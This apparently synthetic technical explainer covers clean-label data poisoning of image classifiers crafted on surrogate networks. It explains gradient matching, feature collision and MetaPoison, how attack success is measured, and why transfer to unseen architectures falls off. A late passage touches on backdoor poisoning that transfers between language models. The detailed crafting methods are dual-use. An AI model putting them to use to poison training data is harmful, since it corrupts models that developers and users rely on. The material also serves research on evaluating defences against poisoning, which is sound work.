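# Crafting data poisons on surrogate models for victims the attacker has never seen

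## What does an attacker not know about the victim model?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of the data that a machine learning model will later learn from, without touching the model itself, so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. This is possible because developers scrape more images and text from the web, or keep more user uploads, than anyone can check by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites Open Images, a collection of about nine million scraped pictures, and a survey in which 28 organizations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

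In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered 500 dog photographs in CIFAR-10, a research dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The 500 photographs were 1% of the set, and the changes were so faint that a person still sees ordinary dogs. Apart from a slight remapping of colours, no pixel value moved by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and every dog kept its correct label. The aim was to make new networks trained on the whole set label one particular photograph of a bird, which nobody had altered, as "dog". Huang and colleagues tried this with ten different birds, computing new changes to the dogs and training six networks for each bird. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but most of the 60 networks labelled the chosen bird "dog".

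The altered dogs are poisons. Researchers call them clean-label because they change only slightly and keep their correct labels. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter (here 1%), and the perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel (here 8). Crafting is the optimization that computes the changes, and it needs a network to run on. The victim network does not exist yet, because somebody else will train it later on the poisoned data. So the attacker crafts the poisons on a surrogate, a substitute network that the attacker trains or downloads, and hopes they will also work on the victim.

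### The two-level problem

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's task as one optimization problem with another inside it. For a single target image it reads:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

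- $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th of the $N$ training images and its correct label.
- $\Delta_i$ is the change that the attacker adds to image $i$, and $\Delta$ stands for all the changes together.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes: $\Delta_i$ is zero for all but $P$ of the images, and no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The poison budget is $P/N$ and the perturbation bound is $\varepsilon$.
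- $F(x,\theta)$ is the output of the network for image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is small when the output agrees with the given label.
- $x^t$ is the target image and $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the label that the attacker wants for it.
- $\theta(\Delta)$ is the set of weights that training on the altered data produces.

The right-hand part is ordinary training by an unsuspecting victim. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of changes, made so that the resulting weights give the target image a low loss under the wrong label. In the example, $N$ is 50,000, $P$ is 500, $x^t$ is the bird and $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is "dog".

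Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for deep networks because $\Delta$ affects the left-hand loss only through $\theta(\Delta)$, the result of a long chain of training steps. Each step depends on the weights before it and on whichever poisons were in that batch. To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs the derivative of that loss with respect to $\Delta$. Huang and colleagues trained their victims for 200 epochs (passes over the training set) in batches of 125 images, which comes to 80,000 steps. Computing an exact derivative means working backward through all of them, with numerical error growing along the way, and every update to the poisons requires a new derivative. Researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, but they use approximations for deep networks. Huang and colleagues look only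 two training steps ahead, while Geiping and colleagues use gradient matching, which makes the training gradient of the poisons point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal. This has not changed much since 2020. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) still describes the problem as hard to solve directly and existing attacks as relaxations of it.

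Even an exact solution would probably disappoint the attacker. The formula treats $\theta(\Delta)$ as if training had one outcome, but two runs on identical data end at different weights. Huang and colleagues argue that an exact derivative for one run would overfit to that run, and that the proper objective is an average over the starting points and paths that training might take. One can widen the average to everything else that the attacker does not know:

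$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_v(x^{t},\theta_v(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $v$ ranges over the victims someone might train, and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over them. The attacker cannot compute this average either, and must approximate it using whatever surrogates are available.

### Four layers of ignorance

The differences between surrogate and victim fall into four layers, which run from the smallest departure to the largest.

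The attacker does not know the victim's random seed, which fixes the initial weights, the order in which images enter the batches, and the random crops and flips that many training procedures apply. Even an attacker who copied everything else about the victim would not know these, because they are set only when training starts.

The attacker also doesn't know the victim's training settings, which include the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the number of epochs, and whether the images are randomly cropped. Changing any of these changes the path the weights take during training, and poisons that work on one path may have little effect on another.

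The attacker may not know the victim's architecture, and a victim is unseen if its architecture was not among the surrogates. Two networks with the same architecture have weights that correspond one to one, even when the values differ. If the surrogate and victim have different architectures, their weights differ in number and arrangement, so the attacker cannot fit poisons to the victim's weights even approximately and has to rely on the two networks responding alike to the same images. Recent work on text classification suggests that architecture still matters. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used a surrogate to choose which texts to poison. Choices made with one transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carried over well to other transformers, while choices made with an LSTM, an older recurrent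 architecture, generally worked less well on them.

The last layer is a defence, which aims to remove or weaken poisons when the victim is trained, for instance by filtering out suspicious images beforehand or by adding noise to the gradients. Unlike the other three layers, which vary for reasons unrelated to the attacker, a defence is meant to make the attack fail.

In practice, a victim with an unseen architecture also has a new random seed and often new training settings. An experiment isolates one of these unknowns only if it holds the others fixed, and the usual names for threat models don't reliably indicate whether it did. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its weights; in a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither. Neither definition clearly covers the training settings. Geiping and colleagues call their attack gray-box and assume the attacker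 knows nothing about the training procedure. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, use "gray-box" for tests with the same architecture and a different random initialization. Xu and colleagues call their setting white-box, which elsewhere means full access to the weights, but their attacker knows only the architecture, the training scheme and the clean data, and their victims start from fresh random weights. That is close to gray-box as defined here. Knowledge of the weights makes sense mainly in transfer learning, where the victim reuses layers that are already trained, because a victim trained from scratch has no existing weights to know.

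### How researchers measure success

Targeted poisoning, as in the dog and bird example, aims at one chosen test image. An attack succeeds only if the victim gives that image the label the attacker chose, not just any wrong label. Geiping and colleagues observe that a target usually loses its correct label before it takes on the chosen one, so counting every wrong label would overstate how well the attack works. Success is also measured only on that exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target, an early attack succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 92% in its original setting.

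Backdoor poisoning trains the victim to respond to a trigger, typically a small coloured patch, which the attacker adds to images at test time. In the problem above, an average over all images of one class with the patch on them replaces the single target $x^t$. Success is the share of patched images that the victim assigns to the attacker's label. In the main gray-box test of Souri and colleagues, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, ResNet-18 victims (a common image network of 18 layers) assigned the attacker's label to 85.27% of patched images and the correct label to 12.96%.

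Success rates for targeted and backdoor attacks aren't directly comparable. A targeted rate of 50% means that half of the victims, over all the cases tried, mislabel their one target image. A backdoor rate of 50% can mean that each victim mislabels half the images in a class. Also, only the backdoor attacker is allowed to alter the test images.

Success rates for targeted attacks need to be averaged over targets and training runs, since some targets are easier than others and the same poisons may work in one run and fail in the next. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some early papers had used a single hand-picked pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes, and as few as ten trials, and that success changed dramatically once they drew the pairs at random. Geiping and colleagues handle the two sources of variation separately. They draw 10 random cases, each with its own target image,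 pair of classes and images to poison. For each case they craft one poisoned dataset and train 8 new victims on it (one on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million images, where training takes a lot of compute). They average over the 8 victims to account for seed and batch order, then over the 10 cases to account for how hard the targets are, and give the standard error of the case averages.

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. In one setting that Geiping and colleagues tested, the success rate was 32.5%, with a standard error of more than 12 points. Xu and colleagues later showed that success varies widely between targets. They ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 with each of the nine possible wrong labels, 900 attacks in all, and trained 8 victims for each attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on every victim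 and 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of the victims. The average of ten randomly chosen attacks could therefore be some distance from the overall average by chance. In a larger sample that deliberately included the images hardest to classify, they also found that a network trained on clean data already gave the intended wrong label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label. They excluded these because poisoning had not caused the errors.

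### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is the success rate on a victim that matches the surrogate minus the success rate on one that does not, in percentage points. Geiping and colleagues crafted targeted poisons on a single ResNet-18 and tested them on three architectures, using the 2020 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues (CIFAR-10, a budget of 1%, a bound of 8, and 100 trials instead of the 10 by 8 protocol). Success was 45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2, a compact network for mobile devices, and 8% on VGG11, an older and plainer design. The gap is therefore 9 points for MobileNet-V2 and 37 points for VGG11.

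With 100 trials, a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The 9-point gap could therefore be chance, but the 37-point gap is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Neither gap is visible in the benchmark's headline figure of 29.67%, which averages the three architectures and so mixes one gray-box result with two black-box ones.

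The subtraction also combines the effect of not knowing the victim's architecture with any difference in how hard the two models are to poison. Souri and colleagues crafted backdoor poisons on ResNet-18 that reached 85.27% on a ResNet-18 victim but only 29.10% on MobileNet-V2, a gap of about 56 points. Poisons crafted on MobileNet-V2 itself reached 72.92% there. So roughly 12 of the 56 points reflect MobileNet-V2 being somewhat harder to poison even when the attacker knows its architecture, though with standard errors near 6 points on each rate, those 12 may be noise. The other 44 come from not knowing the architecture. Few papers also test poisons crafted on the victim's own architecture, which is necessary to separate the two effects.

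Anyone evaluating a defence needs to know the gap in attack success between matched and mismatched surrogates, because it shows how much of an attack was left for the defence to stop. Suppose someone tests a defence on VGG11 with the ResNet-18 poisons from the benchmark, and 5% of the attacks succeed. Only 8% succeed without the defence, so the low rate is weak evidence that the defence works. A fair test needs an undefended control with the same architecture and settings, trained on the same poisons, and attacks on that control must succeed often enough for a drop to be meaningful. This is one reason to prefer matched surrogates, and Xu and colleagues chose their setting because attacks through mismatched surrogates are too weak to show a defender the worst case. However, matched success rates overstate the danger to a developer whose architecture no attacker could guess. The gap protects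 that developer, but only as long as the attacker cannot close it with a better choice of surrogates or more computation.

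## Why do poisons made on one network work on another?

Since the victim won't have the surrogate's weights, poisons can only work if both networks respond to them in a similar way. The attacks of 2018 and 2019 relied on the two networks having similar internal features. That is reasonable when the victim reuses a pretrained network, but much less so when it starts from random weights. Gradient matching, introduced in 2020, requires only that the poisons push the weights of both networks in a direction that helps the attacker.

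### Feature collision

A classification network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer assigns a label on the basis of those numbers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this with an attack called feature collision. The attacker takes a base image $b$ from the class that the target should end up in, and searches for a poison $p$ that looks like $b$ but has almost the same features as the target $x^t$:

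$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x^{t})\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features just before the last layer, and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. Suppose the base image is a dog and the target is a fish. A person labels the poison "dog" because it looks like one. The victim's last layer must then learn to label an image with fish-like features "dog", so it classifies the target, whose features are nearly identical, as a dog too.

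The attack works very well if the features stay as they were during crafting. Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and retrained that layer to separate 900 images of dogs from 900 of fish. They attacked 1,099 targets, using a single poison for each, and succeeded every time. Adding the poison rotated the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees on average. The conditions were favourable, since the attacker knew the frozen weights and the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison.

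Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison failed when they retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, even though training started from the same weights they had used to craft the poison. At the start, the poison's features coincided with the target's. Retraining then corrected the flaw in the early layers that the poison exploited, so the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target stayed in its original class and the decision boundary hardly moved. To overcome this, they used 50 poisons per target and blended the target into each one at 30% opacity, which raised the success rate to about 60% for getting birds misclassified as dogs.

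A victim trained from scratch is even harder to poison, because it learns its features starting from random weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which introduced the convex polytope attack, points out that if the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's, their feature vectors may not even have the same length.

In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared poisoning objectives on CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch. They changed only the quantity that the poisons were optimized to minimize, and kept the poison budget (1%), the single surrogate and the optimization procedure the same. The two alternatives were the original feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space. Surrogate and victim had the same architecture. The table gives success rates with their standard errors.

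| Objective | 6-layer network, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% (± 9.43) | 90.00% (± 3.87) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% (± 7.66) | 3.75% (± 3.56) |
| Feature collision | 52.50% (± 12.85) | 1.25% (± 1.19) |

The difference on ResNet-18 is far too large to be chance. The reason feature collision did so much better on the small network is less clear. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the network being shallow, but the perturbation bound was also twice as large. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original feature collision attack succeeded in none of its 100 trials, which supports the ResNet-18 result.

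More recent results suggest that feature collision fails on CIFAR-10 but not on every victim trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, a feature-collision attack, against VGG networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded at most 3% of the time, except on targets that clean networks usually misclassify anyway, where it succeeded 66% to 69% of the time. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, it averaged 62% over six groups of attacks, compared with 67% for gradient matching. Every rate in these tests is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each group had only four targets with eight victims each, so the averages are rough.

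### Gradient matching

If attackers could add the target image itself to the training set under the wrong label, the victim would learn that label like any other. Clean-label attackers cannot do this, but they can try to have the same effect on the weights. At each step, training moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss, so an image influences the victim only through the gradient it contributes. Geiping and colleagues therefore craft poisons whose gradient imitates that of the mislabelled target. Write

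$$a(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big),\qquad p(\Delta,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

for the gradient of the attacker's goal and the summed gradient of the $P$ poisons. Each has one entry for every weight in every layer, whereas feature collision considers only the features before the last layer. The attacker minimizes

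$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle a(\theta),\,p(\Delta,\theta)\rangle}{\|a(\theta)\|\;\|p(\Delta,\theta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The objective leaves out the gradients' lengths because these vary greatly during training, and no set of poisons could match them at every stage. When Geiping and colleagues matched lengths as well, by minimizing the squared distance between the gradients, success on ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. The squared distance did better, however, on very narrow versions of the network.

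The attacker starts with a surrogate trained on clean data and keeps its weights $\theta^*$ fixed. The attacker selects $P$ images that already have the label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$, adds random changes within the perturbation bound and computes $\mathcal{B}$. The derivative of $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the pixels shows which changes would bring the two gradients closer. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats this 250 times. Geiping and colleagues run the procedure from eight random starting points and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The calculation doesn't use the clean images, so it takes little compute when the budget is small.

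A network with only two weights can illustrate the effect. Suppose that at $\theta^*$ the mislabelled target has the gradient $a=(3,4)$, and the poisons have the summed gradient $p=(4,-3)$ before crafting. The inner product is $3\cdot4+4\cdot(-3)=0$, so $\mathcal{B}=1$ and the poisons don't help the attacker. If crafting changes $p$ to $(4,3)$, the inner product becomes 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$ and $\mathcal{B}$ falls to 0.04.

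The victim also trains on clean images. Suppose their gradients sum to $(-6,1)$, which has an inner product of $-14$ with $a$. Without crafting, the total gradient is $(-2,-2)$, and a training step of size 0.01 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.14. With the crafted poisons, the total is $(-2,4)$, its inner product with $a$ is $+10$, and the same step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.10. However, if the clean gradients were twice as large, $(-12,2)$, the inner product would be $-28+24=-4$ and the step would raise the attacker's loss despite the poisons, even though $\mathcal{B}$ would still be 0.04. A low value of $\mathcal{B}$ therefore does not guarantee success even at $\theta^*$, and the same images have different gradients at any other weights.

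### What Proposition 1 proves

Geiping and colleagues give a condition under which a victim that only minimizes its ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ on the poisoned data also minimizes the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$. The victim trains by gradient descent, $\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\alpha_k\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)$, where $\alpha_k$ is the size of step $k$. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)$ and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)$. The attacker's loss must have a lower bound, and its gradient must not change faster than some constant $H$ times the distance moved. It follows that

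$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)-\alpha_k\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2H\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)\|^2$$

The middle term is the attacker's gain from the step, and the last term allows for the curvature of the loss. The gain is larger whenever

$$\alpha_kH<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^k)\|}\qquad\text{for some fixed }\beta<1$$

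(The printed proposition inverts this ratio of lengths, but the proof in the appendix requires the form given here.) Under this condition, each training step lowers the attacker's loss, which is the first half of Proposition 1. The second half is that if $\cos\gamma_k$ also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onward, then $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^k)\|$ tends to zero. In words, if the two gradients stay clearly less than 90 degrees apart and the steps are small enough, ordinary training brings the victim to a stationary point of the attacker's loss, where the slope of that loss is zero.

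This result is weaker than it may sound. The victim may still label the target correctly at a stationary point. The second half also requires steps that do not shrink too quickly, or training would stop before reaching a stationary point. The result assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, while real victims use small random batches and momentum. The most important limitation is that $\gamma_k$ involves the gradient of the whole training set at every $\theta^k$, while crafting aligns only the gradient of the poisons, and only at $\theta^*$.

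### Does the alignment last?

Geiping and colleagues call lasting alignment the strongest assumption of the proposition, and they tested it by training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. At each step they computed the cosine between the gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient of the current batch, then averaged the values over each epoch. The average was positive for both networks in the first phase of training. It then became negative for the clean network, which means that ordinary training tended to increase the attacker's loss, but it stayed positive for the poisoned network until the end.

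This is the pattern in the two-weight example, and it supports the proposed mechanism. With a budget of 1% and batches of 128 images, a batch contains 1.28 poisons on average, and many batches contain none, so the average cosine need not be large. But the average over an epoch can be positive even if the cosine is negative at many steps, and the proposition requires alignment at every step after some point. The curves also come only from ResNet-18, so they show that alignment can last through a whole training run, but not that it survives a change of architecture.

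Geiping and colleagues use a limiting case to explain why poisons transfer. If there were no perturbation bound, the best poison would be a copy of the target, and its gradient would match the target's at any weights and in any architecture. A bounded poison can only partly resemble the target. Presumably some of what it takes from the target affects most networks alike, and some of it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate, but the argument does not establish the proportion.

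Other experiments in the same paper bear on this indirectly. With a bound of 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be enough, but with a bound of 8, success kept rising with longer training, so the choice of $\theta^*$ seems to matter more when the bound is smaller. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues also trained the surrogate and victim on different random halves of the data, and the attack still succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, or 3 of 5 with 70% of the data removed from each. These samples are tiny, but they make it unlikely that the poisons depend on the exact training set behind $\theta^*$. Souri and colleagues still treat the fixed weights as a weakness and retrain the surrogate during crafting.

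### What governs transfer between models

Proposition 1 follows a single network through its own training. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked what makes an attack computed on one model work on another. They began with evasion, a simpler kind of attack in which the attacker alters a test image to fool a finished model. Suppose the attacker may move the image a distance $\rho$, and moves it in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss $\hat{\ell}$ fastest. To a first approximation, the victim's loss $\ell$ then rises by

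$$\Delta\ell\approx\rho\;\|\nabla_x\ell\|\;\cos\big(\nabla_x\hat{\ell},\,\nabla_x\ell\big)$$

The length $\|\nabla_x\ell\|$ depends only on the victim and measures its vulnerability, meaning how sharply its loss reacts to small changes in the input. The cosine measures how well the gradients of the surrogate and victim align, and equals 1 when the two are the same model. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is trained on different samples of similar data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate's particular training set. Complex models, which can fit their data closely, tend to be both more vulnerable as victims and more variable as surrogates.

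The same reasoning extends to poisoning if $\ell$ becomes the victim's loss on clean validation data and $x$ becomes a poison. The gradient then describes how changing the poison's pixels would alter the trained model. In gradient matching, by contrast, the two gradients being aligned are both taken with respect to the weights of the same network. Geiping and colleagues cite the evasion result of Demontis and colleagues as a reason to expect their own alignment to transfer, but the analogy doesn't prove that it will.

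In their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues tested only availability attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. They trained models on 500 images to tell handwritten eights from nines, and added up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the resulting training set. The surrogates were simple models, namely support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularization (a penalty that keeps a model from becoming too complex). Neural networks and random forests were used only as victims, because computing such poisons efficiently on neural networks was still an open problem.

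Within each model family, weakly regularized victims were more vulnerable to direct attacks. Transferred poisoning attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and victim had the same level of regularization, whereas evasion attacks transferred best on average from strongly regularized surrogates. Alignment predicted how close a transferred poisoning attack came to a direct one. Variability mattered less, and among support vector machines the more variable surrogates even did better. A second test on 300 photographs of faces gave similar results overall, except that simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly in average transfer. Neural networks largely resisted poisons from simple linear surrogates.

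These results come from settings very different from clean-label poisoning of deep networks, where the budget is 1% or less. They still suggest explanations for both parts of the transfer gap, the victim's own vulnerability and its alignment with the surrogate, which Souri and colleagues separated in their MobileNet-V2 tests.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists transfer between models as a direction for future research. Newer work on images deals more with the vulnerability of individual targets than with alignment. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks from different random weights and recorded how often each CIFAR-10 test image was classified correctly across all networks and epochs. They then ran gradient matching on the 50 images in each class that were classified correctly most often and the 50 that were classified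 correctly least often. For airplanes, the attack's success rate was 47.28% on the images that were easiest to classify and 93.83% on the hardest.

This could explain part of the transfer across random seeds. If an image lies close to a class boundary in nearly every clean network, the poisons need to move each new victim only a little, and imperfect alignment may be enough. A larger budget did not make up for a difficult target. In a test with ten images per group, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on easily classified images only from 63.8% to 72.5%, while hard-to-classify images reached 70% with a budget of 0.1%. But the relationship is strong only at the extremes. Over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between the score and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, and on TinyImageNet the score did not predict success consistently.

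Xu and colleagues also measured how far a clean network's weights must move along the gradient of the attacker's goal before the network gives the target the wrong label. Gradient matching tries to imitate this direction, so a short distance should mean an easy attack, and it usually did. For ships, the distance averaged 0.085 for the easiest wrong label to induce and 0.119 for the hardest, with success rates of 93% and 67%. For horses, the order was reversed. All of these tests used surrogates with the victim's own architecture, so they don't test the role of alignment between architectures.

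Poisons for language models have transferred more broadly, though by other means. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) selects poison examples by optimizing on one model, LLaMA-3-8B, and tests the selected sets on nine others. Many of the sets did better than random ones when the backdoor was meant to make models refuse or comply with requests, but results were more uneven for a third goal, labeled "command". Transfer depended on the attacker's goal as well as on the models involved. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that works whichever model generates the poisoned data and whichever model trains on it. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even when the text seems unrelated to it. This mechanism does not involve fitting small pixel changes to a surrogate's gradient, so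 the attack's success gives little reason to expect image poisons to transfer as freely.

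## What do staggered and restarted checkpoints contribute?

Gradient matching fits the poisons to one set of weights and relies on the poisons also working at other weights. MetaPoison, the 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, fits them to many checkpoints at once, which are copies of a network's weights at particular points in training. It uses 24 surrogates, each stopped at a different epoch, and gives a surrogate new random weights whenever it reaches the end of a fixed range of epochs.

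### The MetaPoison algorithm

The attacker first trains the 24 surrogates on clean data from different random weights, one of them for 1 epoch, another for 2, and so on up to 24. Crafting then proceeds in rounds:

1. The attacker copies each surrogate and trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the current poisons. This is the look-ahead.
2. The attacker computes the loss of the target image under the wrong label on each copy, and averages the 24 losses.
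3. The attacker works backward through the look-ahead to find how each poison pixel affects this average, updates the poisons once, and cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation bound.
4. The attacker discards the copies and trains each surrogate for one more epoch on the original data, without poisons.
5. Any surrogate that has passed the last epoch gets new random weights and returns to epoch 0.

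Huang and colleagues run 60 rounds. For surrogate $m$ with weights $\theta_m$, the look-ahead is

$$\theta_m'=\theta_m-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\Delta,\theta_m),\qquad \theta_m''=\theta_m'-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\Delta,\theta_m')$$

and the update to the poisons is

$$\Delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big[\Delta-\eta\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{m=1}^{S}\nabla_\Delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_m'')\Big]$$

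Here $\mathcal{L}(\Delta,\theta)$ is the training loss on the poisoned data, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\eta$ is the crafting step size, $S$ is the ensemble size (24), and $\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects the changes onto the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$.

### Three surrogates over five rounds

Suppose there are only three surrogates, A, B and C, and the last epoch is 3. The table gives the epoch each surrogate has reached when the look-ahead begins.

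| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 (new weights) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 (new weights) | 1 |
| 4 | 0 (new weights) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After round 1, C would move on to epoch 4, so it starts again. B does the same after round 2 and A after round 3. In round 5, the surrogates are at the same epochs as in round 1, but all three have now been trained from different random weights.

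Suppose that in round 1, brightening one pixel of one poison by one unit would change the attacker's loss by −3 on A, +1 on B and −1 on C. The average is −1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. An attacker who had only B would darken it, which would lower the loss on B by 1 but raise it by 3 on A and by 1 on C. Over thousands of pixels and many rounds, such choices produce poisons that work on B at epoch 2 but on few other networks. Huang and colleagues report that poisons crafted on a single surrogate overfitted to its weights at one epoch and failed to steer newly initialized networks.

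### What the average estimates

Each round of MetaPoison uses 24 samples to estimate an average over random weights and training paths, and later rounds draw new samples. If surrogates restart after epoch 24, as the staggering suggests, each restarts two or three times in 60 rounds, so the poisons are crafted against a total of about 80 initializations. Staggering also balances each round by including surrogates from different stages of training. If all 24 were always at the same epoch, some updates would suit early weights and others would suit late ones.

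This average differs from the one that determines success on victims. The surrogates' ordinary training leaves out the poisons, which act on each copy for only two steps, whereas a victim trains on them from beginning to end. The surrogates also cover only the first 24 or so of the victim's 200 epochs, while ResNet20 victims took about 50 epochs to reach their final validation accuracy. MetaPoison therefore estimates how strongly the poisons push a clean network towards the attacker's goal fairly early in training, and relies on these effects accumulating as the victim trains.

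The estimate seems stable. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images to target the same bird image, each with a different random seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six distributions of the attacker's loss on the victims overlapped almost perfectly, but only about half the victims in each set mislabelled the bird. For this target, the remaining variation came from the victim's training run rather than from the crafting, and a good estimate of the average did not remove it.

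### What the ablations separate

Huang and colleagues ran an ablation that varied the number of surrogates to see how much it mattered. Poisons crafted on one surrogate were ineffective, and success tended to rise as they added surrogates, levelling off near 24. This is good evidence for averaging over several networks, but it does not show why averaging helps. A larger staggered ensemble contains more initializations and more stages of training, and either could account for the gain. An ensemble of 24 surrogates all held at the same epoch would separate the two effects, but the published ablations don't include one.

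The reinitialization test varies only the starting weights. Poisons succeeded 60% of the time when surrogates restarted from new random weights, and 51% when surrogates kept their original initializations throughout crafting. These averages come from 100 victim trainings. Huang and colleagues call the improvement modest but significant, but if each rate is based on 100 independent trainings, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could be chance. A small benefit would make sense, since 24 different initializations already provide considerable variety.

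Looking ahead more than two steps made little difference. One step gave clearly weaker poisons, two to nine steps gave roughly the same success, and twelve gave slightly more. The attacker gains more from looking a few steps ahead on many networks than from looking slightly further ahead on one.

### Crafting loss is a poor guide to success

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues poisoned frog images to make victims label an airplane "frog", with a budget of 10%. They saved the poisons at intervals during crafting and trained 20 victims on each saved version. Their loss falls below zero when a network gives the target the intended wrong label. Averaged over the surrogates, the loss dropped from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then stayed flat. On the victims, the loss kept falling and the attack's success rate kept rising for as long as 200 rounds.

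An attacker who watched only the crafting loss would have stopped after 25 rounds, and might have concluded that the attack had failed, because the loss on the surrogates never fell below zero. Two training steps are too few to change the target's label and can only move the network slightly in that direction, but a victim trains for many thousands of steps. Improvements in the poisons that are too small to detect in the noisy two-step loss may therefore still matter over a full training run. The later rounds also fit the poisons to new initializations, which could improve transfer without lowering the loss on the current surrogates.

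The experiment covers a single pair of classes with an unusually large budget, so the figures of 25 and 200 rounds may not apply to other settings. It still gives anyone testing a defence a reason to measure an attack's strength on fully trained, undefended victims, because a flat crafting loss does not show that the attack has reached full strength. The default of 60 rounds may well be too few to reach it.

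### When one trained network is enough

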